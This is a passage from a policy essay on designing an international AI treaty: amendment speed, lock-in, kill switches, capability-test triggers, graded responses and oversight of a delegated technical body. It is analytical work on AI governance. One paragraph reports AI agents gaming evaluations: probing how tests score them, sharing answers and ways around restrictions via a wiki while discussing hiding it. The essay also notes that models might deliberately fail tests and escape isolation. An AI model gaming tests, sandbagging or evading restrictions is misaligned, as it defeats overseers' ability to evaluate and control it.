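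The board could also have adopted a formula that adjusted seats automatically as power shifted. In 1982 Spain proposed that designated seats should go to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, and that the number of seats should grow with the agency's membership. The Soviet Union later objected that the change was too radical. In 1988 a working group compared six ways to apportion seats, including by population, nuclear research and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor would be enough.

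In 1999 members finally approved an enlargement to 43 seats, with five more designated and three more elected, but it still isn't in force. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, and the conference must also confirm, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member to one of eight areas. Nobody has yet adopted such a list. Arab governments had refused to have Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement.

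The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 of the 120 acceptances needed as of June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* had added Niger and Senegal by May 2026, bringing the total to 70. Between 2017 and 2025, about one country a year accepted the amendment. At that pace, the remaining 50 acceptances would take 50 years, and the number required, which was 96 in 2007, keeps rising as countries join.

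The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted, as the sceptics would expect. But Britain, France, Germany and Japan accepted within two years, while Egypt and Nigeria, which pressed for change in the 1980s, still have not. Great-power resistance cannot explain this pattern. Neglect and the quarrel over regional groups seem to explain much of the shortfall in acceptances, and better drafting could have prevented some of it. The IMF, for example, measures consents to its quota increase against the quotas on a fixed date, so new members do not change the threshold.

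### If advanced AI makes a division permanent

Britain and France may keep their vetoes for a long time, but probably not forever, because leaders die, officials reinterpret old rules, and rivals catch up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could remove these causes of change.

An institution run by AI systems could store an exact record of its goals, keep copies in many places, and check each system against the record to correct any drift. It would not depend on soldiers or officials who might rebel. If the main powers set it up together and made it strong enough to defeat any challenger, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper claims only that this would be technologically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

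Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important in history. He later called lock-in a weak point in his case and described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in "most important century"*, Cold Takes). *AGI and lock-in* supplies much of the missing argument, but it relies on AI systems faithfully pursuing the goals their makers set, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

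Even a modest chance of lock-in makes the commitment problem worse. If lock-in occurred in the two-period example, A's chance of winning in the second period would fall close to zero, and that period would last almost forever. A government that expected this would treat the current division as its last chance to get a share, and would distrust any promise to revise the division later.

The same technology could also make promises believable. If both states trusted an AI-run institution to give A its 0.3 in the second period, whatever B wanted by then, A would have no reason to break out. The states would have to trust the institution before it became too strong to correct. They would also have to decide how much of the arrangement to leave open to revision, because a guarantee that B could never escape might be just as hard for the two states to change by agreement. It is probably safest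 to lock in a procedure for revision, with a minimum share for each party.

### Sharing the machines

A more conventional way to make a promise credible is to give the weaker parties physical control over something the stronger one needs. Intelsat's members controlled their own ground stations when the American share of the votes fell. The kill switches and split model in MacAskill's AGI plan would give members similar leverage, and are intended to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

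In the example, this could work because a breakout destroys more of the prize if A's partners can switch off much of what A would seize. If it destroys 30% instead of 10%, A expects only 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.98 from breaking out now. That is less than the 1 that B can offer it in the first period alone, so peace is possible however far A's position is about to decline.

Allies have shared physical control of weapons before. American Thor missiles in Britain, in service from 1959 to 1963, needed two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. A stake without physical control can be worth much less. In 1975 Iran bought an indirect share of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. The two governments fell out after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

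MacAskill's United States would be at least partly in France's position, since half the computing capacity would be on American soil. If training efficiency tripled every year, in under eight months that half could do as much training as the whole could at the start. An American government could also send engineers to disconnect the kill switches. Encryption protects a stored model, but the chips have to decrypt it to run it, which leaves it exposed unless they do so inside secure hardware that the host cannot open.

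Kill switches are also blunt, because a small member could use one to stop the project but not to obtain a larger share of it. Stopping the project would also deprive that member of its benefits. Giving nine governments access to switches would give hackers nine targets, and a leader might threaten to use one in a dispute about trade. The arrangement also covers only data centres that the members know about, so a secret cluster would have no switch.

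Physical controls are most useful if the parties install them early. The Netherlands and Japan can demand data centres and switches while the United States still needs their chipmaking equipment. They would lose that leverage once an American system could design a substitute supply chain.

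## Whether any procedure can keep pace with AI

Even if nobody is planning a breakout and the leading states sincerely want to keep their treaty up to date, they could be too slow. Developers keep improving their methods while someone proposes a change, governments agree on it, and it takes legal effect.

### How long real changes took

Five changes to existing rules illustrate the delay. Only the first, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, needed ratification. It cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. The others went through the quicker procedures for ship safety, health, chemical weapons and EU law.

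| Change | First proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Days from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali Amendment | 2009 | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 808 |
| SOLAS chapter on ship security, by tacit acceptance | November 2001 | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 567 |
| 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations | September 2022 | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 475 |
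| First change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules | 16 October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 193 |
| EU delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments | 31 December 2021 | 9 March 2022 | 4 August 2022 | 148 |

The dates in the second column are not strictly comparable. The SOLAS date is when the International Maritime Organization's assembly decided to prepare new security rules, the date for the health regulations is the deadline for proposals, and the EU date is when the Commission sent its draft to experts.

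Most of the delay often comes before adoption. The nerve agent proposal took 600 days, including 407 before the vote. The Kigali Amendment took about seven years to negotiate. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a new text provisionally before it enters into force. That could remove most of the wait in the last column, but none of the wait before adoption.

Some of the delay after adoption is useful, because shipowners need time to fit equipment and manufacturers need time to switch chemicals. A lower limit on AI training needs less preparation, since a company can comply by not starting a training run. Amendments to an AI treaty could therefore take effect sooner than amendments to SOLAS without being unfair to anyone.

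The date of entry into force can also make a procedure look faster than it is. The Kigali Amendment binds only the states that have ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until October 2022, six years after its adoption.

The EU's delegated act was the quickest of the five, taking seven months from draft to law, even though it was very controversial. In July 2022, 278 members of the European Parliament voted to block it, short of the 353 needed.

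### How far AI moves in the meantime

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter 80% success threshold.

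If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it roughly doubles during the 193 days that the chemical weapons change took to enter into force. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows about 4.5-fold in that time. Over the 808 days that the Kigali Amendment took, the horizon grows 17-fold at the slower rate and 540-fold at the faster one. The gap between the last two figures reflects how little anyone knows about the pace over two years.

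The newest measurements don't narrow the uncertainty. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best model it had tested was already at that level or beyond.

For a compute threshold, algorithmic efficiency matters more. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This equals an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The data end in 2023 and mostly concern how well models predict text, so they miss later gains from reinforcement learning. A sixfold gain a year is a reasonable assumption for a fast case.

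Other evidence suggests a slower rate. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from improvements that help large models much more than small ones. If that is right, the capabilities attainable under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would grow more slowly than those under a limit of 10²⁶.

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the models allowed under a fixed threshold can have gᵗ times as much effective computation. The period in the first row below is the length of an emergency order in MIRI's draft.

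| Delay | Gain of 1.8-fold a year | Gain of threefold a year | Gain of sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 193 days (chemical weapons schedules) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 808 days (Kigali Amendment) | 3.7 | 11 | 53 |

For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 70 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3. A 30-day delay is harmless at any of these rates. In the fast case, most of an increase that large could happen during a delay as long as Kigali's.

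The erosion also begins before anyone proposes a change. Scher and colleagues warn that by the time a treaty takes effect, a model trained at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may be much more capable than one trained at that limit today. They note that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could have matched it within the limit about fifteen months later, in spring 2026. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP by November 2026 to stay as strict as it was when they published it a year earlier.

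The proposed research ban would slow this down. If it held the gain to 1.5-fold a year, a delay as long as Kigali's would loosen the threshold only about 2.5-fold. But the ban cannot withdraw methods already published. A treaty without such a ban needs much faster procedures.

### Limits that tighten on a schedule

States can avoid repeated negotiations by agreeing on future limits at the start. The Kigali Amendment does this for HFCs. It required most rich countries to cut their use by 10% in 2019 and requires an 85% cut by 2036, with no further vote. An AI treaty could start with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and divide it by three every year.

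Uneven progress would soon make such a formula inaccurate. After three years, the limit would be eight times too loose if efficiency had grown sixfold a year, and nearly five times stricter than the parties had intended if it had grown 1.8-fold. Too strict a limit would also do economic harm. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI adds 12% to 13% to world output by 2040 under favourable policies. Governments that hope for gains like that will not want to lose them because negotiators overestimated algorithmic progress.

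A schedule works better as a starting point that a technical body can correct. Under a schedule, a deadlock tightens the treaty instead of loosening it as it would under a fixed limit, so the states that want looser rules have to persuade the others.

To correct the schedule, the body would have to measure efficiency. It could train a small reference model every six months with the best available methods and record how much computation the model needed to reach the same score. But companies would have to hand over their secret methods, and tests on small models would miss much of the improvement in large ones if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

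The schedule would also eventually lower the limit to what a single chip can do. A limit that starts at 10²⁴ operations and falls threefold a year reaches 10²² in a little over four years, and one Nvidia H100 can do that much computation in about four months. Inspectors, who now have to find large clusters, would then need to monitor individual chips.

The chips might enforce the schedule themselves if they contained the secure processor that Aarne and Petrie describe. But Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would need time to develop a design that rival states would trust, and that it would start with an interim standard built from existing technology, which they call better than nothing.

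### Triggers tied to capability tests

A treaty could instead impose a limit once models pass a test, such as breaking into a simulated hospital network without help. More efficient training would then make the limit apply sooner rather than weaken it.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose the parties want to stop before models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and task horizons double every 4.2 months. If the response takes 193 days, horizons will grow about 2.8-fold, so the trigger must be set at 14 hours. If it takes 808 days, the trigger must be set at half an hour, which the best models had passed by early 2025. If it takes only 30 days, the trigger can be set at 34 hours, but METR's present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long.

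A quick response therefore needs harder tests, and tests of advanced AI quickly become too easy. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, about fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The health regulations took longer than that to enter into force after their adoption, so a treaty that named a specific test in its main text might be unable to replace it in time.

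The result can also depend on how the examiner runs the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's puzzle games with its standard software, and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. A trigger set at 80% would have gone off only in the second case. With a large training run at stake, a government would argue for the version that suited its company.

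Gaming the tests is a worse problem. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise scored them. 郑 describes another group of agents, thought to be linked to OpenAI, that edited a German wiki on a large scale to share answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions, and discussed how to hide what they were doing. Those agents apparently wanted higher scores, whereas a company under a treaty would want lower ones, and a capable model might also learn to fail on purpose.

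If dangerous models are rare, many of a test's alarms will be false even when the test is run honestly. Suppose one frontier model in twenty is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 400 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones. A government whose company had to stop training could truthfully object that more than half of the alarms were false.

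False alarms do less harm if the first alarm only leads to closer examination. South Korea's rules already identify high-performance systems by a combination of computation, capability and effect on society, with about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva. A treaty could likewise use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and base what happens next on the results. If the threshold became outdated, inspectors would test the wrong models, but that would be easier to fix than a ban that no longer covered the danger.

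The treaty should also say how experts choose the tests instead of listing the tests itself. The experts could keep several tests secret, replace them often and run them during training, since a dangerous model would already exist by the time training ends.

### Graded levels of response

Liu Chong thinks looking for a single line is a mistake. He heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He published his argument on 28 September 2026, days after the Washington summit. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese news report based on the South China Morning Post's account, summarises it.

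Liu thinks AI is developing too quickly for anyone to draw a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe. He wants the two countries to track how the risks change and match each level of risk with a level of response. They would start with a common vocabulary, agreeing on what degree of autonomy makes a model dangerous, when its behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

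Liu wants a minimum of cooperation that would continue even if the two countries' rivalry got worse. He would not ask either country to adopt the other's industrial policy or share model parameters. 최, a South Korean correspondent in Beijing, reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu puts mutual understanding ahead of comprehensive rules agreed all at once.

This is probably the best of the three ways to cope with the speed of AI development. Officials could move a model from one level to the next without amending the treaty, and misplacing a model by one level would do less harm than banning it by mistake or failing to ban it when they should. Because keeping logs or sharing test results is a small burden, governments could also accept the lower levels now and argue about the highest level later.

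As 郑 explains, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. It lists deceiving evaluators and escaping isolation among the risks developers should recognise.

But levels need more measurement than a single threshold does, because each boundary needs its own test. The definitions also go out of date. An agent that works unsupervised for two days might count as dangerously autonomous in 2026 and as ordinary office software in 2028. Officials would then have to decide whether people had learned to manage the danger or had only got used to it.

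郑 usefully divides that work into facts, judgements about risk, and political choices. A model's escape from its test environment is a fact. Estimating whether it could also escape in ordinary use, and how much damage would follow, requires a judgement about risk, while pausing development is a political choice. A treaty could leave the facts to technical staff and the political choice to governments. The judgement about risk would then be the part most worth debating.

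Experts interviewed by VOA have suggested how the levels might begin. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the US-China channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems. However, these levels cover only notification and don't oblige a developer to do anything.

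OpenAI's own scale of cyber risk shows why the missing obligation matters. The company first treated a model as "High" on 5 February 2026 and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model on 1 September, 208 days later. That is about as long as the chemical weapons change took to enter into force. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release Astra with its most dangerous cyber capabilities restricted. The restrictions may have been the right response, but the company chose them itself. If a treaty had levels without agreed consequences, each government would likewise choose the response for its own companies every time.

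Liu's proposal is open to this objection because a flexible scale lets a government sound cooperative without accepting a limit, and because some of his demands favour China. For example, he argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because most of the best American models are closed to outsiders. A critic in Washington could reasonably suspect that he wants information about American models more than he wants limits on AI.

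American officials have not offered restraint either. When Bessent described the planned exchange of testing methods on 10 November, he made no promise to limit development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development.

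Exchanging test methods could give the two countries some of the vocabulary Liu wants. His question about when to slow or stop training is much harder, because the answer would have to bind whichever country was ahead.

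## Whether a body with delegated powers keeps to its mandate

A technical body could run Liu's levels of response, or lower a compute limit overnight, without waiting for thirty parliaments to approve. But the freedom that lets it keep up with AI would also let it pursue aims its founders never agreed to, and they might find it hard to stop it.

### Agents and trustees

Political scientists usually study this problem with principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define a principal as a party that can both grant authority and withdraw it, and an agent as the party that receives it. In an AI treaty, the member states would be the principals and the technical body their agent.

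Agency slack occurs when an agent acts independently in ways its principal does not want. An inspectorate might shirk by visiting few data centres because inspections make it unpopular. It might also shift policy towards what its staff prefer, such as by using inspections to press for a ban on all AI research. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway that states write into a mandate, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results.

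*Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack 1999) describes how governments keep control of an agent to which they delegate powers. They can restrict its tasks, legal powers and procedures before it starts work. Afterwards they can audit it regularly, or wait for complaints from the people it affects, which is cheaper. If they dislike what they find, they can cut its budget, replace its leaders, overrule it or rewrite its mandate. These controls take time and money, and tight procedures make the agent less useful.

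Too much control can also defeat the purpose of delegating. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone 1998) argues that governments delegate mainly to make their promises believable. A government that has agreed to fine polluters will be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and other governments know it. They have more reason to trust a regulator that the government does not direct. In an AI treaty, every state with a leading company would face the same temptation, so an inspectorate that took orders from those states would not make their promises more believable.

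Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, calls such independent bodies trustees. States choose a trustee for its personal or professional reputation, let it decide by its own judgement, and have it act on behalf of a beneficiary. International courts are her main example. Judges who depend on their reputation may accept political punishment rather than issue a ruling that makes them look obedient.

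Alter also objects that principal-agent theory is nearly impossible to refute. Scholars have used it to argue both that governments control the EU's Court of Justice, because its judges need reappointment, and that the court is fairly independent, because changing its powers requires unanimity.

Governments seem reluctant to leave trustees unconstrained. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation to see whether governments had given the Commission powers for efficiency or for credibility. To his surprise, the powers granted for credibility generally came with more constraints than those granted for efficiency.

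The director-general in MIRI's draft treaty is closer to an agent than a trustee. The two governments that can recall her also decide whether she gets a second term, so she has good reason not to upset either. The president of the European Central Bank, by contrast, serves eight years and cannot be reappointed.

### When a biased expert beats a fixed rule

A body can be worth having even if it does not share its founders' aims, because it knows things they did not know when they signed. Suppose the thirty states agree on what they want to prevent, but know only that the right limit in three years is equally likely to be 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that the loss from setting the wrong limit is the square of the error, measured in powers of ten.

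If the states fix the limit at 10²⁴, they will be right a third of the time and wrong by one power of ten otherwise. Their average loss is about 0.67, which is the variance of the right limit. Suppose instead that a technical body learns the right limit but always sets the actual limit half a power of ten lower, about three times too strict. Its loss is always 0.5², or 0.25, so the states do better by delegating to the body despite its bias.

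In general, delegation is better than a fixed rule when b² < σ², where b is the body's bias and σ² is the variance of changes that were unforeseen when the rule was set. Here the body would have to be wrong by a factor of about six and a half before the fixed rule was better. If the body is also unsure of the facts and its errors have variance v, the condition becomes b² + v < σ². David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used similar reasoning to explain when the US Congress leaves decisions to agencies.

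States can get a better result from delegation by limiting the body's choices. If the treaty forbids the strict body to set a limit below 10²³, it will set the right limit whenever 10²³ is right, and its average loss falls to about 0.17. The body can still use its knowledge within the range the states chose.

Squared losses count a limit that is too strict as exactly as bad as one that is too loose by the same amount. A government that fears extinction would prefer a body biased towards caution, while one with a promising AI industry might prefer a body biased towards looser limits. The calculation also assumes that the states agree on what the right limit is, and the two most important states may not.

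### How many governments it takes to overrule the body

Suppose the present limit is 10²⁴, one state wants 10²³, and another wants 10²⁵. Each state prefers whichever limit is closer to the one it wants. The technical body's freedom then depends almost entirely on how the two states can overrule it.

Suppose one state prefers a limit of 10²³, another prefers 10²⁵, and both must agree to overturn the body's decision. The body can then choose any limit in that range without being overturned, because raising the limit would hurt the first state and lowering it would hurt the second. This gives the body a choice of limits that differ by up to a factor of a hundred. If it chose a limit outside the range, such as 10²², the states could agree to replace it, because both would prefer 10²³.

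If either state can veto the decision, the body can do nothing, because the second state will veto any cut from 10²⁴ and the first will veto any increase. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China this veto over their proposed technical body. The veto would protect both governments from a body that pursued its own agenda, but it would prevent the body from acting on what it knew when the two governments disagreed.

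The body regains some freedom if events move both states in the same direction. Suppose a serious incident leads the first state to want a limit of 10²² and the second 10²³·⁵, or about 3 × 10²³. The second would now accept any limit from 10²³ to 10²⁴, since none is further from its preference than the present limit of 10²⁴. A cautious director-general could therefore propose 10²³, even though that is stricter than the second state wants.

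With more states, the size of the majority matters. Line up the thirty states from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Votes needed to overrule the body | Limits the body can choose safely |
|---|---|
| 16 | Between the wishes of the 15th and 16th states |
| 20 | Between those of the 11th and 20th states |
| 30 | Between those of the strictest and the most permissive state |

Pollack argues that an agent in the EU can drift from its mandate as long as it does not provoke the majority needed to punish it. Ministers have sometimes overruled the Commission by qualified majority, but changing its treaty mandate requires unanimity and ratification. Pollack calls this the "nuclear option" because it is very effective but hard to use. *The Commission and its principals* (2009) concludes that, in trade policy, answering to many governments at once gives the Commission more influence.

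The AI Act gives the Commission considerable room to act because no single government can block a new compute threshold. Under a treaty between rivals, the body would probably have too much freedom if both had to agree to overrule it, and too little if either could block its decisions alone. A reasonable compromise would be to set a fixed range within which the body's decisions stand unless both rivals overrule them, provided that the rivals could agree on the range.

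### What bodies have done with their freedom

Governments have generally delegated the tasks that the theory predicts. Pollack surveyed the powers they gave EU institutions in the treaties of 1957, 1986 and 1992. The Commission and the Court mostly received the job of checking compliance, filling gaps in the treaties, regulating where governments might favour their own firms, and proposing laws. The theory did not predict the powers of the European Parliament, which gained power because governments wanted the Union to be more democratic.

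When governments negotiated the Amsterdam Treaty in 1996 and 1997, they granted further powers but attached elaborate controls to them. The Commission, Court and Parliament tried to influence the talks but had little success because the governments were already well informed. Pollack warns against generalising from treaty conferences to everyday policy, where these institutions have much more influence. His 2003 book, *The Engines of European Integration*, examines everyday policy. According to its publisher's summary, he found that the institutions helped drive the opening and regulation of European markets, but that their ability to do so varied with the discretion governments had given them.

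In 1988 the European Commission, acting at its discretion under a rarely used treaty power, abolished national monopolies on selling telephone equipment without a vote by ministers. France sued, with support from four other governments, including Germany's. In 1991 the Court of Justice upheld most of the measure. Many governments favoured open markets but disliked the Commission acting alone. They could have removed its power only by amending the treaty unanimously.

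Governments' control also weakens with time. Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, argued that scholars who study one treaty negotiation after another overestimate how much governments control in the long run. Pollack's *Theorizing the European Union* (2005) sets out Pierson's reasons. Politicians who care about the next election may give away powers when the drawbacks will only appear later, and nobody foresees all the consequences. New governments inherit bargains they would not have made, and usually need a large majority or unanimity to undo them. Companies and other groups adapt to the rules and defend them.

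Equal pay for women is a good example. France had the principle written into the 1957 treaty partly because it feared that countries with lower wages for women would undercut its industries. The principle had little effect for years. Then in 1976 the Court of Justice ruled that a Belgian air stewardess could rely on it directly. In 1990 the court ruled that it also covered company pensions, which exposed employers to enormous bills. All twelve governments agreed at Maastricht to limit most pension claims to work done after the 1990 ruling, but they did not overturn the principle.

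An AI inspectorate could become entrenched in the same way. If it certified data centres, companies would spend billions building to its specifications and then oppose any reform that made those buildings obsolete. A government that signed in 2027 to calm voters after an incident might leave its successors with a body they could neither direct nor abolish.

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, with several co-authors, compiled the broadest data on how authority has changed across international organisations. They coded the formal rules of 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010 and gave them separate scores from 0 to 1 for delegation and pooling. The delegation score reflects whether bodies outside governments' direct control, such as secretariats and courts, could settle disputes, or could propose or take decisions on matters such as membership, budgets and policy. The pooling score reflects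 whether governments could be outvoted, whether decisions bound them, and whether decisions needed ratification.

Delegation grew over the six decades, while pooling changed less. Some of that growth came from new international courts. Alter counted seven permanent ones in 1985 and 26 by 2008. Organisations with many tasks tend to delegate more, and those with many members tend to pool more, because a veto for every member would paralyse them. By that pattern, an AI treaty with many members and a single task would be more likely to use majority voting among governments than to create a powerful independent body.

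The scores describe what the rules allow, so they cannot show whether a body kept to them. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) studies sixteen UN institutions and finds two combinations that lead to slack. Both include staffing rules that favour the institution over its member states. One adds wide access to outside parties, and the other adds extensive powers and a vague mandate. The sample is small, but an AI body could easily fit both descriptions. It would deal constantly with companies. Governments would also be tempted to give it a vague mandate because they could not foresee how the technology would develop.

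### Germany's court and the limits of EU powers

Someone has to decide whether a body has exceeded its mandate. In the EU, the Court of Justice and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court both claim the final authority to decide this, and they have argued about it for more than thirty years.

The dispute intensified when Manfred Brunner, a former Commission official, challenged Germany's ratification of the Maastricht Treaty. In October 1993 the German court allowed ratification, reasoning that the EU drew its legitimacy from its democratic members. Majone recounts that the judges called these members the "lords of the Treaties" and held that they had never given up their power to leave. The court also claimed the right to check whether EU institutions stayed within the powers Germany had agreed to transfer, and said that acts beyond those powers would not bind Germany. Yet the Court of Justice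 had ruled in 1987 that only it could declare an EU act invalid.

If the European Union's own court alone decides how far the Union's powers extend, the member states depend on a judge that belongs to the institution it is judging. But if every national court can decide, the same rule may bind some members and not others. Majone adds that the democratic character of the member states cannot justify everything the Union does, because one task of its institutions is to protect citizens' rights even against a majority of governments.

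For years the German court was careful not to use the power it had claimed. In 2010 it promised to act only against a manifest breach that significantly shifted the balance of powers, and only after asking the Court of Justice for its view. It followed that procedure when reviewing the European Central Bank's plan to buy the bonds of governments in trouble, and accepted the plan in 2016.

The next bond case ended differently. The central bank began buying government bonds in March 2015 to raise inflation, and had bought more than €2 trillion of them by the end of 2019. German claimants argued that this was economic policy, which the treaties leave largely to the member states. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled seven to one that the Court of Justice's reasoning on proportionality was incomprehensible and that both its judgment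 and the central bank's decisions exceeded EU powers. They gave the bank three months to show that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects, such as losses to savers. Otherwise Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part.

Three days later the Court of Justice replied in a press release that it alone could rule on the validity of EU acts. The European Central Bank did not respond directly to the German court, but it discussed proportionality at its June meeting and let the Bundesbank pass documents, some unpublished, to the German government and parliament. Parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. In April 2021 the German court rejected an attempt to enforce its ruling further.

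The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to use all available means to avoid a repetition. The promise had limited value because a government cannot give orders to its constitutional court. In December 2022 the German court rejected complaints against the EU's €750 billion recovery fund but still claimed the right to review EU powers. Poland's constitutional tribunal had gone further in October 2021, holding that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

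The German ruling made a very independent body explain itself, but it came five years after the purchases began. Europe avoided a break because nobody involved wanted one. Under an AI treaty, legal challenges from national courts would also be uneven. An American court could order officials to stop cooperating with an international inspectorate, and Beijing might suspect that the ruling suited the White House. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to issue such an order against its government's wishes.

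### Who would judge an AI body

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries outside the executive council can join its discussions only by invitation, and no court reviews the technical body's decisions.

Some of those decisions would be very valuable to companies. Under Article IV, the body can allow training runs above the ban threshold for activities that the director-general deems safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It also keeps a list of approved training methods, the only ones that monitored runs may use. A company could gain more from one exemption, or from getting its method listed, than from years of lobbying over the general limit.

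An outsider who suspected favouritism would have trouble proving it, because the test results are secret by default. Secrecy has undermined international decisions before. In 2001 a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had shown him the evidence.

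The Security Council responded in 2009 by creating an independent ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from people on the sanctions list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions lapse after sixty days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep them or one member refers the case to the full Council. The ombudsperson sees classified evidence only if the government that holds it agrees to share it.

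A reviewer for an AI treaty could have a similar role. She would examine the tests behind each new limit and publish her conclusion without the details, and a limit she rejected would lapse unless the council agreed to keep it. She might get better evidence than the ombudsperson does, because developers would have to give the technical body all their training code and data for monitored runs, and copies of the model on request. But she would need her own technical staff to avoid relying on the people she was reviewing.

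Governments can also divert a body from its mandate through the staff they lend it. Many inspectors in the first UN weapons commission in Iraq were on loan from governments that paid their salaries. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new one whose inspectors were UN employees. AI inspectors would see training methods that companies and governments badly want, so it would matter even more who employs the inspectors.

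The more ordinary danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, even without bribery. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Boeing did not make clear to the regulator how powerful it had made new flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

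An AI body would depend on companies for similar reasons. The people who understand the newest models mostly work for the firms that build them, are paid far more than officials, and may hope to return if they leave to join the body. In the earlier example, the body's bias caused a loss of 0.25, and a fixed limit caused a loss of 0.67. If companies kept the body poorly informed, so that its errors had a variance of 0.5, its total loss would be 0.75 and the states would do better to keep the fixed limit. The loss would be the same if the firms also changed the body's bias from half a power of ten too strict to half a power of ten too loose, but many governments would consider a limit that is too loose much more dangerous.

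Treaty drafters can reduce this dependence by giving the body its own computing power, paying its staff well and making them wait before joining a developer. They can also protect employees who report their companies and let firms complain about exemptions given to competitors, since a rival laboratory is more likely than a diplomat to notice a suspicious exemption.

Majone would add a duty to give reasons. He cites a complaint that British law encouraged regulators to explain as little as possible, because a court has less to review when a regulator has given no reasons. An AI body could cite secrecy to do the same. It should have to write down its full reasons for every new limit and exemption when it decides, even if only the reviewer can read them all. Any party to the treaty, including those without a seat on the council, should be able to ask the reviewer to examine a decision.

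## What holds when the parties cannot agree on a change

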